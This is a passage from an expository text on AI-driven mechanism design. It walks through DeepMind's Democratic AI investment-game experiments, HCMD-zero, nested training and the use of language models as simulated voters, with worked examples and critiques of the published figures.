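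A retrained planner later achieved higher output and welfare than the simple rule, again with more inequality, but the players preferred the simple rule. They rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again.

The reason is less clear, because the researchers explained to players how the simple rule worked but told those under the planner only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Players may have been responding to the explanation, the greater equality or both. Each group also rated only the mechanism it had played under, so players did not vote directly between the two. Some of the same researchers had earlier trained a planner on votes in a different game, which the next section describes.

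### Comparing the methods

| Method | Guarantee of honesty | Readability | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or integer program | Exact for the listed types | Good for small tables | Every type, its probability and its utilities |
| RegretNet | None, but low measured regret | Poor | Many sampled types |
| RochetNet | Exact for one participant | Good for short menus | Many sampled types |
| PreferenceNet | None, but trained for low regret | Poor | Sampled types and people's comparisons |
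| Learned voting rules | None in general with three or more options | Good for a few weights, poor for a large network | Sample rankings or utilities |
| Deep Incentive Design | None; it predicts behavior instead | Poor | Payoffs for many sample games |
| Code from a language model | None unless the designer adds a test | Good | Past or simulated ballots |
| Reinforcement-learning planner | None | Poor | A simulation, or records of people playing |

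Researchers can partly make up for a mechanism's poor readability after training. Kong and colleagues audited an auction network by breaking its internal signals into 512 features, at most 32 of which are active for any bidder and item. They then strengthened or weakened individual features to see how the auction's results changed. This analysis may satisfy an auditor, but it is unlikely to help a resident who wants to know why she has to pay.

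A designer can also combine methods. An exact program can find the best possible vote share for a small version of the problem, and the designer can check whether a network comes close to it. Once the network has found a good mechanism for the full problem, the designer can look for a simple rule that behaves similarly, as Koster and colleagues did, and let participants vote on that rule instead.

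## Training a mechanism to win votes

Democratic AI is a method for training a neural network to share out money in a way that people will vote for. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, recorded people playing a game, trained networks to imitate them, and then trained a mechanism to win the imitators' votes. They then had new people vote between that mechanism and a rival. They could add the new games to their records and repeat the process.

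### The investment game

Four people play together. In every round, each receives some coins and decides how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and the mechanism divides all of it among the players. One randomly chosen player, the *head* player, receives 10 coins a round. The other three, the *tail* players, all receive the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group.

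If player $i$ contributes $c_i$ coins from an endowment of $e_i$ and gets a payout of $y_i$, they earn $y_i + e_i - c_i$ in that round.

Each group first played ten practice rounds in which everyone got an equal share of the fund. They then played ten rounds under one mechanism and ten under another, voted, and played four more. The players knew the mechanisms only as "referees" A and B, and had to learn from experience what each one rewarded.

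### Three ways to share the fund

Koster and colleagues chose three existing rules as rivals. Let $C$ be the total contribution, $\rho_i = c_i/e_i$ the fraction of their coins that player $i$ contributes, and $P$ the sum of those fractions. The payouts are

$$\underbrace{y_i = \frac{1.6\,C}{4}}_{\text{strict egalitarian}}, \qquad \underbrace{y_i = 1.6\,c_i}_{\text{libertarian}}, \qquad \underbrace{y_i = 1.6\,C\,\frac{\rho_i}{P}}_{\text{liberal egalitarian}}.$$

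The strict egalitarian rule ignores how much each player contributed, and the libertarian rule returns to each player their own contribution plus its growth. The liberal egalitarian rule rewards players for their choices but not for their starting wealth, so giving 4 coins out of 4 earns as much as giving 10 out of 10.

Suppose the tail players have 4 coins each. The head player contributes all 10 coins, and the tail players contribute 4, 2 and 0. The fund grows from 16 to 25.6.

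| Player | Coins | Contribution | Strict egalitarian payout | Libertarian payout | Liberal egalitarian payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 10 | 10 | 6.40 | 16.00 | 10.24 |
| Tail 1 | 4 | 4 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 10.24 |
| Tail 2 | 4 | 2 | 6.40 | 3.20 | 5.12 |
| Tail 3 | 4 | 0 | 6.40 | 0 | 0 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, the tail player who gave nothing earns the most, with 6.4 coins from the fund and 4 kept. Each contributed coin grows to 1.6, but only 0.4 returns to its contributor, so each player earns more by contributing less. Under the libertarian rule, all 1.6 returns to the contributor, so everyone earns the most by giving everything, but the head player stays far ahead of the rest.

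The liberal egalitarian rule narrows that gap and weakens the head player's incentive to contribute. In the example, the head player gets back 10.24 for 10 coins. If all three tail players had also given everything, each player would have received 8.8, and the head player would have done better to keep the 10 coins. When the tail players give everything, they must each have more than 5 coins for the head player to earn more by giving everything than by giving nothing.

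In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions followed much the same pattern, falling over the ten rounds under the strict egalitarian rule and rising under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players with 2 or 4 coins quickly learned to contribute, but the head player's contributions stayed flat. To win votes, a mechanism therefore has to help the three poorer players without discouraging contributions from the player who can add most to the fund.

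### Imitating the players

Training the mechanism on live players would have been too expensive and slow, so the researchers built *virtual participants*. Each is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one round to the next. It takes in every player's endowment, contribution and payout, and outputs a probability for each contribution from 0 to 10 coins, excluding amounts the player doesn't have. Training raises the probability of the contribution the real player made next.

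The training data came from pilot games that about 4,000 people played under many mechanisms and endowments. Koster and colleagues then tuned the networks on games played by 384 new people, some with endowments missing from the training data. Imitation can pick up habits that a formula for self-interest would miss. For example, most head players started by contributing none, half or all of their coins.

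The virtual participants also needed a way to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout relative to their endowment. If $R_A$ is the sum of $y_i/e_i$ over the ten rounds under mechanism A, a virtual participant votes for A over B with probability

$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

This is the S-shaped vote count from the previous section with a slope of 1.4. The researchers got similar mechanisms with a wide range of slopes.

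With the payouts in the table, if the game lasted only that one round, the head player would vote for the liberal egalitarian rule over the libertarian one with a probability of 31 percent. The three tail players would do so with probabilities of 79, 66 and 50 percent, for an expected total of 2.3 votes out of 4. Over ten identical rounds, the differences in payout would be ten times as large. The head player would then almost certainly vote for the libertarian rule, and the first two tail players would almost certainly vote for the liberal egalitarian one. The third tail player's probability would still be 50 percent, so the expected total would be 2.5.

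The formula counts only the coins a player gets from the fund, not the coins they keep. Suppose a tail player contributes 4 coins a round and gets 4 back under A, but contributes nothing and gets nothing back under B. They earn 4 coins a round either way, but $R_A$ exceeds $R_B$ by 10, so the formula predicts an almost certain vote for A. Training on these votes therefore favors mechanisms that draw more coins into the fund, which usually raises total earnings because coins in the fund grow.

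The votes in the later experiments broadly supported the formula. Relative payout helped predict votes in contests against every algorithmic rival. The absolute number of coins paid out also helped in contests against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, where it was the stronger predictor by Koster and colleagues' test statistics. The best predictor of a player's vote was their answer when asked which referee would be better for them personally.

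### Choosing a rival by tournament

The mechanism had to win votes against something during training, so the researchers looked for the strongest rival they could find. They placed the three rules in a family with two adjustable numbers:

$$y_i = 1.6\left[(1-v)\big(w\,c_i + (1-w)\,c_{-i}\big) + v\,\frac{C}{P}\big(w\,\rho_i + (1-w)\,\rho_{-i}\big)\right],$$

where $c_{-i}$ and $\rho_{-i}$ are averages over the other three players. The number $w$ controls how much a player's payout depends on their own contribution, and $v$ controls whether the rule counts coins or fractions of wealth. Setting $w = 1$ gives the libertarian rule when $v = 0$ and the liberal egalitarian rule when $v = 1$. Setting $w = 1/4$ gives everyone an equal share.

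The researchers then held simulated elections between pairs of rules from this family. The liberal egalitarian rule beat all the others. In the results Koster and colleagues published for nine of the rules, it won 53.3 percent of the virtual votes against the libertarian rule and 50.6 percent against an even mixture of the two. It won about 65 percent against rules that paid players only for what others gave.

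No majority cycle appeared, so there was a single strongest rule to train against. The structure of the family probably helped prevent cycles. Raising $w$ won more votes at every value of $v$ in the published results, so the rule that did more to reward a player's own contribution won most contests. A designer who could divide the fund in any way would face cycles, as in the earlier division of 18 among three people.

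The approach still depends on researchers knowing which family of rivals to search. Balaguer and colleagues later trained a mechanism without any outside rival (see the next section).

### Training the network

The mechanism is a *graph network*, which treats the four players as points with a line between each pair. It applies the same calculation to every line, using the numbers of the two players at its ends, and adds up the results at each point. It then converts the totals into four positive shares that sum to 1. If two players swapped endowments and contributions, their shares would swap too. A player's share therefore can't depend on whether they are labeled player 1 or player 3, but it can depend on how rich they are.

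The network takes only the current round as input. The researchers left out memory so that people could describe the finished mechanism as a simple relationship between contributions and payouts.

In each of 10,000 training steps, 512 groups of virtual participants played ten rounds under the mechanism and another 512 played under the liberal egalitarian rule. Pairing the games produced 2,048 votes. The program then adjusted the network to increase the expected number of votes, $J$.

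The adjustment is not straightforward, because virtual participants contribute whole coins. A tiny change to the network changes payouts smoothly, but it changes contributions only by making some of them more likely. If $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and $\bar J$ for the average of $J$ over the batch, the program estimates the best direction by averaging

$$\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{payouts change}} \;+\; \underbrace{(J - \bar J)\sum_i \sum_{t=2}^{10} \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \log p(c_{i,t})}_{\text{contributions change}}$$

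over the simulated games. The left-hand part measures how votes would change if everyone contributed the same as before and only the division of the fund changed. The right-hand part accounts for how players respond. It starts at round 2 because players choose their first contribution before they have seen the mechanism do anything.

Suppose the head player contributes 10 coins in round 5 in half of the games and none in the other half, and the mechanism wins an average of 2.6 votes when the player contributes and 2.2 when they don't. The overall average is 2.4, so the games with large contributions get a weight of +0.2 and the others −0.2. The program then shifts the payouts in rounds 1 to 4 in whatever way makes the virtual head player more likely to contribute 10. Training can therefore find mechanisms that win votes by changing players' behavior as well as by dividing a given fund more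 popularly.

### How people voted

In the second experiment, new groups played under the trained mechanism and one of the three existing rules. The trained mechanism won more than half of the votes against each rule.

| Rival | Votes for the trained mechanism | Published share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 54.5% |

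The four members of each group had played the same games, so their votes were not independent. The researchers therefore tested for significance by reshuffling the votes of whole groups, and all three results were significant.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Koster and colleagues report 2,508 participants in this experiment but 3,260 votes, although each person voted once. In the contest with the liberal egalitarian rule, the preprint's breakdown by endowment adds up to 1,768 votes for the winner, which would make its share 53.8 percent. That share is probably correct, because it implies 3,284 participants, and adding the 756 and 736 people in the other two main experiments gives the reported total of 4,776. The correction would make the narrowest victory slightly narrower but wouldn't change who won.

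The result also depends on how unequal the players were. The table gives the trained mechanism's percentage of the vote. The last column is for a mechanism trained on simulated "rational" players.

| Coins per tail player | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian | Rational-player mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 | 62 | 44 | 55 |
| 4 | 70 | 67 | 52 | 51 |
| 6 | 63 | 58 | 58 | 67 |
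| 8 | 69 | 58 | 51 | 64 |
| 10 | 71 | 60 | 65 | 48 |

Koster and colleagues report that the trained mechanism won 47.4 percent of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule "under the most unequal conditions" and conclude that the two mechanisms did about equally well there. That figure combines the groups in which tail players had 2 coins with those in which they had 4. With 2 coins, the trained mechanism won only 162 of 372 votes, or 43.5 percent. If the votes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 80 tries, but it would do so more often if group members tended to vote alike. The published test could detect only a win for the trained mechanism, not a defeat.

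The simulation did not predict this. Virtual participants gave the trained mechanism between 51 and 52 percent of their votes against the liberal egalitarian rule at every level of inequality, whereas people gave it between 44 and 65 percent. The network takes endowments as an input, so it could have copied the liberal egalitarian rule for the poorest groups and tied. But it was already winning 51.3 percent of the virtual votes in those groups, so it had no training incentive to switch. The error probably came from the virtual participants, since a more flexible network trained on the same votes would have had the same problem.

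### What the mechanism learned

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the trained mechanism broadly pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute. The main difference is that it returns almost nothing to a player who contributes less than about half. Suppose a tail player in the earlier example gave 1 of their 4 coins instead of 2. The liberal egalitarian rule would pay them 2.56 if the other payouts per unit of $\rho_i$ stayed the same, while under the trained mechanism they could expect close to zero.

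The mechanism must always hand out the whole fund, so whatever it withholds from one player goes to the others. Players therefore compete to contribute a larger fraction than the rest of the group. When everyone in a group had 10 coins, the mechanism also paid large contributors more than the libertarian rule would have. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that this helped players learn sooner that contributing was worthwhile. The mechanism balanced total earnings and equality well compared with the other rules.

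This combination compensates for low starting wealth, as an egalitarian might want, but is harsh on people who contribute little, so it doesn't match any one of the political positions behind the three rules. Koster and colleagues infer that people in this kind of game like a mechanism that penalizes free riders.

The players' own explanations are harder to interpret. In a questionnaire after the vote, they tended to describe the trained mechanism as more transparent and predictable than the strict egalitarian rule, which gives everyone a quarter of the fund. Players may have called the trained mechanism predictable partly because they liked it, and they may also have meant that they could see how to earn more under it.

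### Training on rational players instead

If people simply try to earn as much as they can, a designer could train the mechanism on simulated players who do the same and skip the human data. To test this, the researchers trained a second mechanism with the same network and the same voting formula, but different virtual contributors. Koster and colleagues gave each of these players a level of generosity $g_i$, which determines their contribution and changes after every round:

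$$c_i = \frac{e_i}{1 + e^{-g_i}}, \qquad g_i \leftarrow g_i + \alpha_i \frac{\partial}{\partial g_i}\big[y_i + e_i - c_i\big].$$

The player knows exactly how the mechanism works and moves their contribution toward whatever would have earned more in the current round, assuming that nobody else changes theirs. The learning rate $\alpha_i$ varies between players and averages 3. A player with 4 coins and an average learning rate who contributes 2 coins at first will contribute 0.6 in the next round under the strict egalitarian rule and 3.4 under the libertarian rule.

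In the third experiment, 736 people played under both trained mechanisms, and 421 of them (57.2 percent) voted for the one trained on imitations of people. When endowments were unequal, the rational-player mechanism paid mostly the tail players and gave little to the head player. Human head players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody, including the three tail players whose votes these payments seemed likely to win. When all players had 10 coins, the two mechanisms were almost identical and the vote split nearly evenly.

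Both kinds of virtual participant voted by the same formula, so the difference must come from how they contributed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that human data can matter for predicting contributions, but weaker evidence against rational models in general. The rational players it used looked only one round ahead and did not anticipate how others would react.

Similar simulated players have worked well for a different goal. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) trained a mechanism for a version of the same game entirely on simulated players who adjust their contributions step by step toward higher earnings. The training maximized the players' total earnings over the whole time they were learning. When 236 groups of people played the game, the mechanism did better than equal, random and proportional sharing, much as it had in simulation. However, the researchers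 had to discard 39 percent of the responses because players had dropped out.

The contrast may arise because a mechanism can win simulated votes by moving coins from one head player to three tail players, which works as long as the simulated head player is slow to stop contributing. Moving coins between players doesn't by itself raise total earnings, so a mechanism trained for earnings benefits less from this kind of error in the simulated players.

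### Competing with human referees

The researchers also asked whether people could design an equally popular mechanism. They recruited 61 former players as referees, trained them for up to an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Each referee practiced on three games with virtual participants and had to answer questions about how the game worked. They then divided the fund for a group of four new players, who also played under the trained mechanism. The tail players in these groups had 4 coins each.

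There were 244 players, but some dropped out before voting, which left Koster and colleagues with 219 votes to analyze. The trained mechanism received 62.4 percent of the votes, though the preprint gives 63.3 percent. In the 43 groups where everyone finished, its share was 62.2 percent.

People take longer than a program to divide a fund, so players might have preferred the program for its speed. The researchers therefore delayed the program's decisions by intervals taken from human referees in a pilot study. The program ended up slightly slower on average than the human referees it competed with, so speed does not explain its popularity.

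The human referees responded less than the network to what players contributed. They were more reluctant to give the head player a low payout, and they gave too little extra to tail players who contributed most of their few coins. They had the advantage of remembering how each player had behaved in earlier rounds, but the network had trained on about five million simulated games. The network beat referees who had brief training, but it is unknown how experienced referees would do.

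### What the ballot protected against

After the vote, the group played its last four rounds under one of the two mechanisms, drawn at random with each mechanism's chance equal to its share of the votes. As shown earlier, honest voting is the best strategy under this rule. Each vote adds a quarter to the chance of playing all four rounds under the voter's preferred mechanism, so it is worth as much as playing one round under that mechanism instead of the other.

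Players received at most £8, including their base pay. Even if all of that had been spread evenly over the 34 rounds, each round would have been worth only about 24 pence. For a player who earned a fifth less under one mechanism than under the other, an honest vote would have been worth about 5 pence. That is enough to make lying a mistake, but a player who wanted to reward fairness or punish a stingy referee would have lost very little money by doing so.

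The researchers also barred people from taking part again. Someone who expected to return might have voted against a mechanism they liked, hoping the next version would suit them even better. The random assignment of roles weakens this incentive further, since a head player who returned would probably be a tail player next time. However, the researchers recruited on two platforms over several months without recording identities, and say they can't be certain that nobody played twice.

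Players knew from the end of the practice rounds that they would be voting, so they could still have tried to influence each other's votes. A player who liked the first mechanism could have withheld coins under the second to make it look bad to the others. Each vote this changed would have been worth one round's difference in earnings between the mechanisms, the same as the player's own vote. This would rarely have increased the player's total earnings, because there were only three other votes to change and withholding could have meant up to ten rounds of lower earnings.

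Koster and colleagues call the game incentive compatible because players earned real money from their decisions. In the stricter sense used in mechanism design, the term applies to the ballot but not to the trained mechanism. The mechanism cannot reward honest reporting because players in the investment game choose contributions and never report their preferences.

Majorities played no part in the training or the ballot, although the researchers also describe the contests as majority elections. The program maximized the average number of votes, and the published results combine votes from all groups, so readers can't tell from a 54 percent share how many groups had a majority for the trained mechanism. They can check this with the data and notebook in DeepMind's *hcmd dai*.

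### How far the result extends

The size of the groups affects which mechanism wins. The head player holds 45 percent of the coins in a group with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, and 63 percent in a group with endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2. Neglecting this player was a losing strategy because one person's withdrawal could ruin the fund. In a group of a thousand, no single rich person would have that much power. A mechanism that took heavily from the rich might survive longer, or rich people might withdraw together. An experiment with four players can't show which would happen.

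The game also leaves out much of what people argue about when they divide wealth. It assigned the 10-coin endowment at random, so no player could claim to have earned it. Endowments stayed the same from round to round, regardless of earlier play, and players could not talk to one another. In later work on a shared pool that could run dry, Koster and colleagues named the fixed resources and the lack of memory as simplifications in the earlier study. All the players were online workers in Britain and the United States.

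The practice rounds may have especially hurt the strict egalitarian rule. Players had already spent ten rounds under equal shares, often while contributions fell, before they met this rule as a referee. The screen then showed the referee's division next to an equal one, so this referee appeared to do nothing. In further tests, the researchers added a set of rounds under the libertarian rule after the practice rounds. They report that their mechanism still won in every condition they checked, but they did not publish the figures.

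Players also judged the mechanisms only by experience. A written explanation, or learning that one of the mechanisms was a computer program, might have changed their votes. Koster and colleagues leave both questions open, and present the method as a way to develop policies for people to consider, not to put AI in charge.

The trained mechanism won more votes overall than each of its rivals, but each group compared only two mechanisms. The program had also trained against a single opponent, so most players might still prefer some other mechanism. The rich were always the minority in these groups, which made a vote for redistribution easy to defend. A later section covers cases where the majority gains at the expense of people who are already worse off.

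## Keeping the simulated voters accurate

A program can use simulated voters to find a new mechanism, but people may behave differently under that mechanism than the players the simulation copied. Tacchetti and colleagues describe this as a general paradox, in which designers need good models of people to find a successful mechanism but need the mechanism to collect data for those models. Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique. A rule that describes how people behaved under old policies may fail once a new policy gives them reasons to behave differently.

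### Refitting the model in rounds

HCMD-zero, which Balaguer and colleagues tested on the investment game, moves toward a good mechanism in stages and collects new data at each one. It starts with a random mechanism and repeats four steps:

1. Groups of four people play two games under the current mechanism, and each person votes for the game they preferred.
2. The researchers fit one network to the contributions and another to the votes, using the data from every round so far.
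3. The program improves the mechanism by *self-play*. Two copies of it compete for simulated votes, and the program adjusts it in whatever direction would win more votes.
4. Every version so far competes against every other in simulation. The researchers stop when the newest version no longer beats the older ones by a meaningful margin.

Training doesn't use an outside rival mechanism, so the designer doesn't have to find a strong one first. Training took seven rounds and 1,656 participants, and the whole study cost about $40,000. Balaguer and colleagues report 1,242 games, compared with 4,809 in the earlier study that trained against the liberal egalitarian rule.

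The finished mechanism then won 54.3 percent of new participants' votes against that rule, with a p-value under 0.06, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The earlier mechanism had won about the same share against the same rule, so HCMD-zero did roughly as well with a quarter of the games. The two mechanisms also ended up similar. When the tail players had 8 coins each but gave only 2, a head player who gave nothing received about 17 percent of the fund under the fourth version and 6 percent under the seventh.

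The data also show *behavior shift*, meaning that people's choices changed as the mechanism did. Balaguer and colleagues measured each model's error in predicting contributions in each round. On the fourth round's data, the second model's error was about 23 percent higher than the fourth model's, and the third model's was about 14 percent higher.

Behavior shift probably doesn't explain all of that gap. The second model was trained on 118 groups, the third on 169 and the fourth on 270, including the groups in the test. The fourth was also a larger network. A cleaner test would train models of equal size on equal numbers of groups from different rounds, then compare them on groups that none of them were trained on.

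### Votes between two runs of the same mechanism

In step 1, both games use the same mechanism. Any difference between them comes from how people happened to play, so the votes partly reflect luck. A tail player might vote for the first game because the other players were more generous in it.

This variation is still useful. If the player earned 20 coins more in the first game, her vote is evidence of how much she cares about earnings, and no difference between mechanisms confuses the comparison. But it can't show what she thinks of the mechanism itself. Suppose she values her earnings $x$ and also some fixed property $m$ of the mechanism, such as how harshly it treats small contributions. Her probability of voting for game A might then be

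$$p(A) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(x_A - x_B) + \beta\,(m_A - m_B)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from earlier sections. When both games use the same mechanism, $m_A = m_B$ and the second term disappears, whether she loves the harshness or hates it. Combining seven rounds of data doesn't help, because the term disappears from every vote.

The vote model used only endowments, contributions and payouts, so it had to treat 20 coins from generous partners the same as 20 coins from partners who feared a penalty. Two runs of one mechanism may also differ less than two different mechanisms do, and the model would then have to extrapolate. People in the study first compared two different mechanisms in the final contest with the liberal egalitarian rule, so that contest is much better evidence of endorsement than the simulated ones. A designer could get such evidence sooner by having some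 groups in each round compare the current version with the previous one.

Using the same mechanism twice also affects the incentive to vote honestly. In the final contest, the majority vote was binding, so honesty was the best strategy. During training, both options were the same, so no vote could change the mechanism. Balaguer and colleagues describe players as knowing that the mechanism changed between games. During training that belief was mistaken, and it was the players' only financial reason to vote honestly.

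### Copying behavior or inferring goals

HCMD-zero uses *imitation*. Its networks predict what people will do from what people did in similar situations, without assuming anything about their goals. An *incentive-based* model instead infers what people want from their choices and predicts that they will pursue it under the new mechanism. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that both can predict poorly outside the conditions they learned from. Imitation misses sudden changes in group behavior, such as the jump in telephone adoption once enough people have telephones. An incentive-based model's training data may never include the choices that would reveal what people want.

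Both failures can occur in one small case. Ten residents are considering a car-sharing scheme. Each resident values membership at 1 for every other member, plus a personal amount, which is 0 for the first resident, 1 for the second and so on up to 9. If the fee is 9.5, nobody joins, because membership is worth only 9 to even the keenest resident. If the fee is 8.5, the keenest resident joins. Membership is then worth 8 + 1 = 9 to the next resident, who also joins, which makes it worth 7 + 2 = 9 to the one after that. Eventually all ten join, and all are better off than if nobody had.

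Suppose the association has only tried fees of 9.5 and above, and nobody has joined. An imitation model trained on this data will probably predict that nobody joins at 8.5 either, and that residents will be indifferent between 8.5 and 9.5. In fact, all ten would vote for 8.5.

An incentive-based model given the personal amounts would predict this. But the data show only that each amount is below 9.5, and they would look the same if every amount were zero. In that case, at 8.5 nobody would want to join alone, although everyone would gain if they all joined. The model would then have two equilibria, with no evidence about which one the residents would reach.

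A model can also learn hidden differences between people without assuming that they maximize anything. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) introduces a *social world model*, a network trained to predict what a group will do next under a given mechanism. One part of the system infers each agent's lasting traits, such as skill, from a complete game. Another part learns to infer the same traits from only the game so far, so that the planner can use them during play.

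In simulations of choosing sites for facilities and organizing teams, this method earned more than standard ones and needed fewer interactions with the agents it modeled. In a version of the AI Economist's simulated economy, it matched the productivity of a standard method and produced greater equality.

Separating lasting traits from changing behavior makes sense when the mechanism keeps changing. However, Zhang and colleagues tested the idea only on artificial agents, and they aimed to improve welfare rather than endorsement. Inferring traits also creates an incentive problem. If the planner raises taxes on workers who appear skilled, a skilled worker may gain by building slowly to appear less skilled.

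### Letting participants adapt before each update

A planner with a good model of people can still go wrong if it doesn't wait for them to respond. Suppose a planner wants to maximize tax revenue, and a worker who faces a tax rate $\tau$ eventually settles on an effort of $1-\tau$. At a rate of 0.5, effort is 0.5 and revenue is 0.25. If the planner treats effort as fixed, raising the rate to 0.9 seems to increase revenue to 0.45. But once the worker adjusts, effort falls to 0.1 and revenue to 0.09.

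*Nested training* avoids this mistake. In an inner loop, simulated participants adapt to a fixed mechanism. In a slower outer loop, the program updates the mechanism and then starts again with new participants. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer and colleagues trained a mechanism $\theta$ on participants with strategy $\phi_t$ as follows:

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t + \gamma_p \nabla_\phi R_p(\theta, \phi_t), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \gamma_m \nabla_\theta \sum_t R_m(\theta, \phi_t).$$

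Here $R_p$ is what a participant earns, $R_m$ is the designer's objective, and $\gamma_p$ and $\gamma_m$ set the size of each adjustment. The sum includes every stage of the participants' learning, so the mechanism's score depends on both what they end up doing and how quickly they learn to do it. In the resource-sharing game, the participants took 10 learning steps for each of 5,000 updates to the mechanism. A designer who wants endorsement could set $R_m$ to predicted votes instead of total earnings.

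The right length for the inner loop depends on how fast participants adapt. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li et al., 2025) varied this length in a simulated economy where one language model sets taxes and others play up to 100 workers who choose their hours.

| Steps between tax changes | Welfare, as a share of the estimated best | Approximate number of tax changes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62% | 39 |
| 16 | 65% | 38 |
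| 64 | 85% | 31 |
| 128 | 90% | 47 |
| 256 | 90% | 23 |

The last column is the length of each run divided by the number of steps between changes. The 256-step planner did far better than the 8-step planner even though it made fewer attempts, so the gain probably came from giving the workers time to adjust. In a separate measurement, the workers finished adjusting after about 120 steps.

Nested training makes the simulation consistent with its own participants, but it doesn't show that real people adapt in the same way or at the same speed. Karten and colleagues did not test their taxes on real people.

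### Language models as stand-in participants

A language model can respond to a description of a mechanism that nobody has used yet, so it can simulate voters when there are no human data. However, the simulated result can contain large errors even when the model predicts individual voters with high accuracy.

If a simulation gets 15 percent of the votes wrong, its error in the overall share could be anything from 0 to 15 percentage points:

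$$\text{predicted share} - \text{true share} = \frac{\text{false yes votes} - \text{false no votes}}{n}.$$

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B the profiles of survey respondents from three US presidential elections and asked how each person had voted. Both models were right about 85 percent of the time for 2020. But for 2016, Claude put the Democratic share 9.4 points too low among men and 8.6 points too high among women. These errors almost canceled out, so its overall estimate was only 0.1 points off. Across the three elections, Claude exaggerated the gap between men and women about threefold.

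Asking Claude five times didn't help, because it gave the same answer every time for more than 99 percent of respondents. Telling it not to under-represent the preferences of voters' racial or ethnic communities raised its largest error for a racial or ethnic group in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

Leaving gender out of the profiles cut Claude's largest error for a gender group by 42 percent, and leaving out education cut the largest error for an education group by 64 percent. But leaving out race increased the average error across racial groups by 42 percent. Accuracy for individual voters barely changed in all three cases, so a designer who checked only that would have missed these effects. The trained mechanisms won only about four points more than half the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, so errors of this size could easily reverse a predicted result.

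Language models' answers also vary too little. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared eight language models with *decision models*, a newer type that assigns a probability to each option instead of writing an answer. The comparison used a spending survey, five economic games (including a public goods game) and an experiment in which job applicants chose between two offers.

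In the games, language models were better at giving typical human answers, while the leading decision models came closer to matching the full range of human answers. A test that rewards typical answers can therefore be misleading. One such test measures how often a model's answer is more common among people than a randomly chosen person's answer. If 40 percent of people contribute everything, 35 percent contribute half and 25 percent contribute nothing, a model that always contributes everything scores 60 percent, while a model that matches these proportions exactly scores only 33 percent.

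In the job experiment, the share of people choosing an offer changed gradually with the pay gap, but language models tended to switch abruptly from one job to the other. Voters simulated this way might all change sides at once, turning a narrow human majority into a landslide. They would also provide little gradient for training, much like a vote count with too steep a slope. The original experimenters estimated that 25 to 30 percent of applicants chose at random, but almost none of the models reproduced this randomness. If 30 percent of voters chose at random, a mechanism that 60 percent of the others preferred would win only 57 percent of the vote.

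More capable models won't necessarily fix this. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews studies in which models became more deterministic as they grew more capable, and studies in which models were more cooperative and altruistic than people. Saxena and colleagues also note that all their human data came out before the models were trained, so the models may have seen the results. None of these tests had a model choose between two mechanisms that people had also tried and voted on, but an endorsement objective requires predicting that kind of choice.

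### Checking the model between updates

A designer can test for these problems by keeping some mechanisms out of the training data. Holding out part of the data from one mechanism isn't enough. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which people decide how much of $20 to give away. If everyone gives between $6 and $9, a language model told to pick a number in that range will match any random half of the data. The same instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to share. An instruction to be self-interested but fair could apply to both games.

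Manning and Horton used fewer than 200 human choices from one game to choose instructions for a language model that describe different depths of strategic reasoning. They then compared the simulated players with 4,500 people on 1,500 new games, drawn from a set of 883,320. In the average game, the simulated players gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as the same model did without instructions. This is good evidence that the method can transfer to new rules, but each person made only one choice, whereas voters in the investment game had ten rounds to learn how each mechanism worked.

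It is usually better to test a model on many mechanisms with a few groups each than on a few mechanisms with many groups. With $n$ randomly chosen mechanisms and $k$ groups for each, the variance of the estimated average error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(S + \frac{V}{k}\right),$$

where $S$ measures how much the model's error differs between mechanisms and $V$ how much it differs between groups under the same one. Suppose $S = 1$, $V = 4$ and the designer can afford 300 groups. Ten mechanisms with 30 groups each give a variance of 0.113, while 100 mechanisms with three groups each give 0.023. Research on public goods games shows that broad testing is practical. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) covered 360 versions with 7,100 participants, and the resulting models predicted the effects of punishment in new experiments better than experts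 did.

Each test also needs fresh participants, because returning players bring habits from an earlier mechanism and may have had reasons to distort the data. But if the same people will live under the finished mechanism for years, the designer needs a separate, longer trial to see how they behave once they know it well.

The next safeguard is a limit on how far the mechanism can move before the designer collects more data. HCMD-zero allowed 2,000 training updates in each round except the last, which had 10,000. Karten and colleagues instead limited how much the rule itself could change, allowing each tax rate to move by at most 20 percentage points at a time. For a mechanism that divides a fund, let $w_i(c)$ be player $i$'s share when the group's contributions are $c$. The designer could require that

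$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{c \in D} \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \big|w_i^{\text{new}}(c) - w_i^{\text{old}}(c)\big| \le 0.1,$$

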